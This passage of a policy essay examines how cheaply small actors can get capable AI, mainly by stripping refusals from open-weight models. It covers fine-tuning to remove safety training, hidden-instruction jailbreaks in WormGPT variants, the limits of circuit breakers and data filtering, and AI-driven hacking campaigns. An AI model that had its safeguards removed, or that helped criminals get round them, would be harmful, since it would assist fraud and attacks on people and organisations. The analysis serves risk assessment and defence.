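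None of the estimates is very reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and that relaxing some assumptions can change an estimate by almost an order of magnitude. Still, almost all the evidence points to a rapid fall. Premise 1 holds even at 3x a year, and the difference between 3x and 20x is whether small actors wait years or months to afford a given capability.

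### Small budgets against large ones

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that training a model of a given ability costs less over time, so more people can afford to do it. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model over time.

If training becomes ten times more efficient, a group with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million, and a firm with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion. The firm still has a hundred times as much effective compute, so it still reaches new abilities first. Dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the largest spenders' models and then become cheap enough for others to develop.

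How much the firm's lead matters depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and small actors catch up near one. Writing a convincing fraudulent email may have such a ceiling, in which case a criminal doesn't need a frontier model. In direct contests, such as financial trading, whoever has a slightly better model may take most of the gains. So the access effect is more relevant to the spread of unaligned models, while the performance effect is more relevant to whether a few firms keep control.

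Large firms' budgets have grown. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year to what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, and on their value of k, cheaper chips would add about 0.04 more. So a group that spends the same amount every year improves quickly but still falls further behind the best models. The 0.3 estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but even the top of that range is below 0.55.

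The difference is mostly extra compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. Grogan gives outside estimates of what OpenAI's runs cost: $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. That is a rise of nearly 5x a year. A broader academic analysis, which Grogan also cites, found that costs rose about 2.4x a year across leading models.

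OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tests. Grogan concludes that leading models no longer need enormous pretraining runs. This may be partly right, but a small actor still couldn't afford to develop one. A run that costs much less than $500 million can still cost far more than $10 million, and that figure excludes the extensive research OpenAI had to do before it could choose a smaller run.

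### Whether improvements help small runs as much

The estimates above assume that an improvement that saves a large developer 90% of its compute saves a small developer 90% too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption and found that it doesn't hold for the move to the Transformer, the most important improvement of the last decade.

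The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows with scale. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that the Transformer would need 352 times less compute.

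The other improvement they found to depend on scale is Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training text of roughly 20 tokens per weight. Developers had previously made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this was worth another 3.7x at the same scale, and everything else they counted was worth 2.6x. The gains multiply to about 3,360x, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of that in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20x, less than the gain from a decade of better chips. They conclude that large developers have gained more from better methods than small ones have.

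This is true, but "small" in their experiments is very small. At DeepSeek's prices, 10^16 FLOP costs less than two cents and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $21,000. A group with $100,000 can therefore already get most of the benefit, and the fall from $100 million to $100,000 in the table above stays entirely above the $21,000 level. The finding suggests a disadvantage for someone training on a laptop, but not for a small actor with a budget of that size.

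It could still matter for improvements made since 2023, which the study doesn't cover and which might help only in runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The study also extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million weights.

A bigger worry for premise 1, also from the same paper, is that two changes may have produced most of the past gain, and developers can't make the same changes twice. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x. A developer who already uses a good recipe might therefore see much slower progress than the historical average suggests. The later estimates of 6x and above suggest that progress hasn't slowed so far, but they don't show why it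 should continue.

### Data, skill and chips

A small actor with enough money still needs trillions of tokens of good text. Much of the raw material is free, because anyone can download large crawls of the public web. Turning it into good training data is harder, and Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. If so, small actors benefit only as far as others publish that data, which they sometimes do. Gundlach and colleagues cite a team that claimed its new dataset cut the compute needed tenfold, although most of the older web datasets in the team's study were within 3x of each other.

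Small actors are also limited by skill. DeepSeek wrote its own software to train in low-precision arithmetic and to keep 2,048 chips busy while they exchanged data. The methods are public, but a newcomer still has to make them work. A failed $5 million run would use up half of a small actor's money, while a large firm can absorb several such failures.

Renting makes chips easier to get, and in most countries, renting 2,048 of them for two months is an ordinary commercial order. American export controls make this harder in China. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips.

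### A forecast for the 2030s

A forecast from November 2025 estimates the cost of training a model that gives scientific advice as well as a human expert, including advice on biological weapons. It assumes that training takes 10^35 FLOP and that the effective compute a dollar buys roughly triples each year. On these assumptions, a leading laboratory could afford the model in the early 2030s, and by the end of that decade it would cost a few million dollars to train.

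The 10^35 figure comes from a method that underlies Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The method estimates how much of a model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it apart from a human's. More training compute makes the model a better imitator, so the judge needs more text. When telling them apart would take more text than a whole scientific paper, the model counts as equal to the scientist who might have written the paper.

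Epoch AI reasonably treats the result as an upper bound. A model could become a useful adviser long before its papers were indistinguishable from a scientist's, and someone might find a way to train it with far less text. There is also an error in the other direction, because a model that can write a convincing paper about growing a virus may lack the practical knowledge needed to grow one.

The forecast's numbers are also inconsistent. At 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^35 FLOP costs about $160 quadrillion. In the forecast, chips improve by at most about 250x and methods by at most about 10,000x, a combined 2.5 million-fold improvement that would lower the price to about $65 billion. Owning chips for years instead of renting them might reduce this by a factor of ten or more, but not to a few million dollars.

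The forecast may be right, but only if the model needs about a thousand times less compute than the forecast's figure of 10^35. Epoch AI corrects for the upper bound by multiplying each estimate's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which would turn 10^35 into about 10^32. The final price would then be below $100 million, and a developer that owned its chips might get it down to a few million.

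The assumed rate of improvement is no more certain. Epoch AI took its baseline from computer vision, where the compute needed fell by about 2.5x a year, with a range of roughly 1.8x to 6x. Compounded over fifteen years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about a hundred million. What a leading laboratory can train today will probably be much cheaper to train in ten years, but estimating the date and price of an ability that no model yet has is mostly guesswork.

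### What $1,000, $100,000 and $10 million buy

At $2 an hour, $1,000 buys 500 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train a model with about 2 billion weights from scratch. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A model of that size would now cost less than $500. Models this small would write fluent English but be of little other use. These estimates assume that a beginner uses chips as efficiently as DeepSeek does, which is optimistic.

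The same money goes much further on an existing model. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), researchers trained models with 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights to summarise reasoning, and each run took 8 to 18 chip-hours, or less than $40. Other projects cost a few thousand dollars, such as DeepScaleR, which cost about $4,500 according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026). That paper argues that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly selects among abilities a model already has. If so, the training is cheap because those abilities came from pretraining that someone else paid for.

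A group can train a useful specialist model for $100,000. Tencent's translation model HY-MT1.5 has 7 billion weights, and its pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost roughly $80,000. The Hugging Face draft also gives a guess of under $100,000 and rates the model as at least equal to Google's Gemini 3 Pro at translation. A general model trained for the same amount would be far weaker than the leading models. Repeating the further training that adapted a Llama model with 70 billion weights to South-East Asian languages would cost $150,000.

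A budget of $10 million would pay for the final runs of both V3 and R1, with about $4 million left for experiments and staff. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading closed models of 2024. The chip time for V3.2 would cost $6 million at $2 an hour or $12 million at $4, and the Hugging Face draft rates the model as similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of GPT-5, both from the second half of 2025. So at the lower price, $10 million now buys the chip time for a model about as good as some leading closed models of 2025, if the buyer already has the data and knows how to use it.

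DeepSeek had both, which is one reason not to count it as a small actor. It grew out of a hedge fund, owns a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars, and has never been short of money, according to its chief executive. A small actor could pay for the final run of V3, but DeepSeek could spend far more. The other models in the table of published costs don't come from small actors either. Meta, OpenAI and MiniMax are large or well-funded companies, and the Swiss institutions had a national supercomputer. These models show that a small budget can cover the chips for a strong model, but not that a group with only $10 million can build one from nothing.

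## Altering a released model instead of training one

A small actor who wants a capable unaligned model can alter a released one, whose developer has already paid for the training. Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That much compute would cost nearly $10 million at the price DeepSeek assumed for its chips, excluding research, salaries and failed runs. An independent evaluation in April 2026 found that less than $500 of compute and about ten hours were enough to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%. The alteration cost roughly a twenty-thousandth as much as the training compute.

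### What it costs to remove refusals

Removing a released model's safety training was already cheap in 2023. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did it with one chip and a budget of less than $200, on a family of models in which Meta had invested heavily in safety training. Afterwards the largest model, with 70 billion weights, refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two sets of test questions and kept its abilities on two general tests.

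Two general tests can't rule out damage to a model's other abilities. OpenAI has provided better evidence by altering one of its own models in the same way. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a copy to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did well on tests such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They had to adjust the training settings slightly to get this result, which suggests that a careless attempt can make a model worse.

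Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to spend even $500, because somebody has already made one and shared it. Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* These counts are a poor guide to harm, because many of the models are probably small or nearly identical, and plenty of people want fewer refusals for harmless reasons. But they show that the skill needed to alter a model isn't much of a barrier, since only one person needs it.

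For some purposes, nobody has to remove a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked recent open-weight models to carry out cyberattacks in simulations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but not consistently enough to stop them. According to a report on a joint British and American assessment in Forkast, a trade publication, Kimi K3 helped with attacks "without pushback".

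Closed models can be altered too. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's own paid fine-tuning service. Unlike the developer of a released model, however, the developer of a closed model can detect this and cut the customer off. Toh and Jain also conclude that a safety test of a released model is weak evidence about altered copies, which nobody tests before people use them. If a developer reports that its open-weight model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, that figure covers only the unaltered model, which is the one a law-abiding user will run.

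### How far released models are behind

An altered model can do roughly what the original could, so the danger depends on how capable released models are. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI estimates the lag with its Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than its October 2025 estimate of about three months (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

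The four-month figure may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because closed models improve in jumps. An open-weight model may match the best closed model of four months ago while the newest closed model is well ahead of both. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range runs from about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

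The best evidence on cyberattacks is from AISI, which used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so both open and closed models might do worse against a real company.

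Later evidence suggests that the lag on cyberattacks is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Who measured it | Ability | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
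| AISI | Cyberattack | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's figures show the gap on cyberattacks narrowing, but Epoch AI used a different method and a later model, so its figure doesn't establish that the gap has widened again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. There is some reason to doubt that they will. According to Forkast, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of a simulated attack on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. The assessors called these findings preliminary and gave them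 wide margins of error.

The lag also varies by type of ability. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5, but 40% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. Someone who uses an open model therefore gives up very little if they want it to explain things, but much more if they want it to carry out a long task alone.

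A model half a year behind the best closed models can still be dangerous. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use that half-year to prepare only if they have access to the best closed models.

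### The hardware needed to run one

The best released models are far too large for a home computer. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. NVIDIA lists its H100 and H200 data-centre chips as the supported hardware for the earlier Kimi K2.5. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need about 20 of them just to load, or about 10 if its weights were compressed to half a byte each.

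Twenty such chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but renting them at $2 to $4 an hour each would cost $40 to $80 an hour. A group with $10,000 could afford that for several days. Altering the model takes more chips for a short time, because training needs more memory than running does, but the Kimi K2.5 result shows that the bill can still be small. The need for this hardware does keep most hobbyists from running the largest models privately. It also gives rental companies some chance of noticing a suspicious customer, though they may not know what the customer is using the chips for.

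Using an unaltered model through a commercial host is even cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host can refuse to serve a particular user or altered model, so a careful criminal would still have reason to rent chips and run a private copy.

Smaller models avoid the problem but lag further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a person with a gaming computer can run a model that is at most about a year behind those of the leading laboratories.

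### Adding abilities the model lacks

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new skills. If it never learned to find a certain kind of software flaw, it still won't be able to. A more ambitious attacker could try to train the missing skill into a released model. The most thorough public test of this is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b.

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with a strong technical team and a seven-figure budget for chips, who could continue training a released model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version of the model on biology questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology,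 a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. It did better than human experts on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, but worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after being trained on that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

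The hacking version hardly improved. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks it never succeeded without hints, and neither did o3. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues think it improved so little because these were its main weaknesses, rather than a lack of hacking skill. More attempts would have helped, but they estimate it would take 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might accept that, but on a live system so many failures would probably alert the defenders.

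According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

The test is much more informative than counting refusals, and other developers should copy it. But its result supports only the narrow claim that a well-funded attacker in mid-2025 would probably have struggled to turn this particular model into something much worse than what was already available. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. A real attacker could also spend months on the model, or return to it later with better methods. And gpt-oss-120b is no longer a strong model. Epoch AI gives it 140.8 points, more than 10 below Kimi K2.6, so the failure to make it dangerous is weak evidence that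 its successors would be safe.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that shifts as new models are released, and that it made the decision without outside oversight. The first objection is strong. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a level that nobody would have approved at once. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. The second objection is partly right, since SecureBio helped with the testing but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

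### Copying a closed model by distillation

An attacker who can't teach a model a skill directly might do it by distillation, which means training the model on a stronger model's answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Training on finished solutions also often costs much less than having the model discover them by trial and error.

Anthropic alleged in 2026 that rival developers were distilling its models on an industrial scale, which is why Amodei wants governments to act against distillation. This matters to the argument about small actors because distillation may explain why open-weight models lag closed ones by so little. Blocking it would lengthen the lag if open-weight developers keep up mainly by copying closed models, but would do little if they keep up through their own research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the copying explanation. Outsiders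 also have trouble checking it, because the web now contains so much AI-written text that a new model can come to resemble another without anyone intending it.

Distillation has limits too. In their hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on successful solutions from an early version of o3 and saw no improvement. They also had gpt-oss-120b reword the solutions in its own style, in case unfamiliar phrasing was the problem, and that didn't help either. This was only one experiment, on a model that had already been trained extensively, but it suggests that a small actor can't count on a few hundred good examples to copy a stronger model's ability to carry out long tasks.

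Blocking distillation also doesn't undo distillation that has already happened. Once a company has trained an open-weight model on a closed model's answers and published the weights, anyone can download that model and use the abilities it gained without opening an account with the closed firm. A small actor therefore benefits from distillation that only a larger company could afford.

### Training a model to resist alteration

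Filters and monitoring don't come with a downloaded model, so any lasting defence has to be in the weights. Developers can train the model to be harder to change by later fine-tuning. In a simple version, the developer simulates the attack by repeatedly disturbing the model's internal activity in a way that would bring out harmful answers, then trains the model not to give them. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes harmful material, so that it can't produce a useful answer.

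These methods work reasonably well against clever prompts but badly against fine-tuning. Casper, who has developed some of them, says the best survive a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, perhaps a couple of hundred. A step is one update to the weights, and a couple of hundred take very little time or money. One prominent method also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make this too much trouble for most people.

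Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so further training can quickly get the model to use it again.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Prompting can't extract information that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

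The filter had two steps. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model then decided which of the rest to keep. The strictest version skipped the second step and discarded every document with two or more terms, including some harmless biology. Running the small model added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

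The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is not itself dangerous but overlaps with knowledge that could be. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. So they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model didn't see the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects were no worse.

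They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $70 to $140. Afterward, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of that subject matter than the ordinary one. Circuit breaking, which they tested for comparison, failed much sooner, and even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles undid it.

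This is the best published result for a defence inside the weights, but it has a large gap. The filtered models could still use the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing it, so an attacker could supply the missing papers through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right papers has less need of a model. That is fair for an expert, but a novice may need the model because the papers are too hard to follow.

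The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and an attacker could use far more. At DeepSeek's prices, training one of these models from scratch would cost less than $40,000, so a determined group could build its own unfiltered version. Filtering would be most valuable in a model that costs millions to replace, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test such a model. Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, and that nobody knows whether this means they would need stricter filtering.

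OpenAI had less success with a larger model, gpt-oss. It reused an existing filter to remove hazardous material from the pretraining text and also roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The two did about equally well on biology tests. This doesn't contradict O'Brien's result, because a model trained on half as much text about a subject may still learn most of it. But it does mean that a developer can truthfully claim to have reduced dangerous training data and still release a model with as much knowledge as before.

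Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but doesn't prevent simpler behaviour, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests, which a model easily picks up again. Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws couldn't help people fix them, and would probably be worse at programming too. Filtering therefore offers the least protection against cyberattacks, where open-weight models are already capable, even though it is the best method for preventing help with biological weapons.

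Filtering also depends on the developer's cooperation. A company that wants the most capable model may see no reason to throw away 8% of its documents. Casper found little consistent reporting of what the makers of popular open-weight models do about safety. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so nobody can add it to models people have already downloaded.

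## What small actors have done with open-weight models

Downloading a capable model and removing its safety training costs a few hundred dollars, so misuse would be common by now if ability were the only constraint. Recorded misuse is growing quickly, especially in hacking. Most of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe and can detect only attackers who leave traces.

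### Trained, altered or used unchanged

No publicly known case of misuse involves a small actor that pretrained its own capable model, though at least one seller has claimed to have done so. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a chatbot for criminals whose creator advertised custom-built language models that needed no other company's service. Google found that Xanthorox relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. A group that trained a model in secret might escape notice, but it would have little reason to spend millions on something it could download. The closest case is GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI trained and released for general use. Other people then built GPT-4chan and a criminal chatbot called WormGPT on it.

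WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023, and its author promised that it would write phishing emails and malware. Enterprise Security Tech reports that it cost €60 a month, or up to €5,000 for a private installation. Other sellers have since reused the name. According to The Decoder, the security company Cato Networks traced one later version to Grok, a closed model from xAI, and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Both versions used hidden instructions to bypass the model's safeguards, a method that requires no training. CyberScoop reports that sellers usually assemble such tools from open models and other existing software, so customers pay mostly for the work of putting them together.

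Altering a model is far more common than selling one to criminals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 from which people had deliberately removed the refusals. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of these, so deleting an original no longer makes the model unavailable. After a program that automated the removal came out in late 2025, the number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) used a different search method and had already found 11,598 models by March 2025. They averaged more than 15,000 downloads, but a few very popular ones raised that average, and fewer than 8% had passed 10,000.

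It is harder to find out what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used one, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest, including many ordinary chatbots, could be used for good or bad purposes. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the applications and nobody checked the results by hand, so the proportion is a rough estimate. Modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse imagery with AI, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

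The most serious recorded hacking seems to have used models much as their developers released them. The attackers' advantage came from a harness, software that gives a language model tools and a way to organise its work. In 2026 a Chinese security engineer published a harness called ARTEX for testing network defences. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives the model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Users can connect it to models from DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI or many others. By the end of October, spies, extortion gangs and at least one person apparently acting alone had used it.

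### What holds back each kind of actor

The individual attacked South Korean banks in a series of thefts between late September and early October 2026. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated and found that the attacker had run ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model, with some use of GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the breaches affected 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank.

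CrowdStrike thinks that one person in China was probably responsible. If so, neither money nor skill was much of an obstacle, and the attacker took too little care to avoid being caught. Records of the AI sessions were in open folders on the internet, and in one session the user asked for help with a CV and gave an age of 26 and a home city. The identification remains uncertain. A man who answered a telephone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

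Harnesses reduce criminal groups' need for skilled members. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August, and one researcher described the people behind the activity as low-skilled amateurs. Fear of being caught probably deters people who sell criminal tools more than people who use them, because sellers have to advertise. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) notes that WormGPT shut down after public exposure. A gang that runs a downloaded model privately avoids that risk, although collecting a ransom could still expose it.

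Small firms vary more. Venice.ai openly sells access to models that don't refuse requests, and paid the creator of a popular "uncensored" series to make one from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. The law and the firm's reputation limit what it can do, but cost hardly does, since it charges 20 cents per million tokens the model reads. Another firm, with about ten employees, sold hacking software to at least four groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $40,000 to $70,000), according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. One customer's activity overlaps with that of a group the US Justice Department says China backs, so the firm may have had little to fear from the police at home. Researchers learned about the firm because it had left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. The screenshots show that the firm had used ChatGPT,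 a closed model, to help decrypt a victim's messages.

State-backed groups have skilled staff, money and protection from their governments. They aren't small actors if the state would spend more than $10 million on a model for them, but their methods show what a small actor could do at little cost. The best-documented case involves Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for an espionage group linked to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used a single ARTEX controller, running mostly on a DeepSeek model, to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies.

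CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. It also said that the group had compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but it has only moderate confidence in some of those cases. The true number is at least nine and probably much higher.

The computing was cheap. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $280 at Venice's price. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that such tools let small teams attack many targets at once. But Vapor Panda had assets that a newcomer would lack. For an attack on one Greek government body, the human operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory containing keys that apparently still worked.

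Hardware costs limit which models attackers choose. As of August 2026, researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had recorded no attack that used Kimi K3 and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Governments and even criminal gangs could afford to rent the chips it needs, so "too expensive" probably means that DeepSeek does the same work for less money.

### How well Kimi K3 attacks a network

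UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack that AISI also used to measure the capability lag. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

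The gap was wider on a test in which models tried to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's computer. The best closed models did this for about 20 of the flaws.

The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. One success in ten attempts is enough to show this, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack, so a real network might be harder to attack.

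The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so these scores don't show what an ordinary attacker could get from the public versions, which have them on. Kimi K3 helps with attacks as released, so it may be the more useful tool for someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, despite its lower scores.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the more frightening possibility, and the best evidence about them is an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Nobody taught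 them the techniques.

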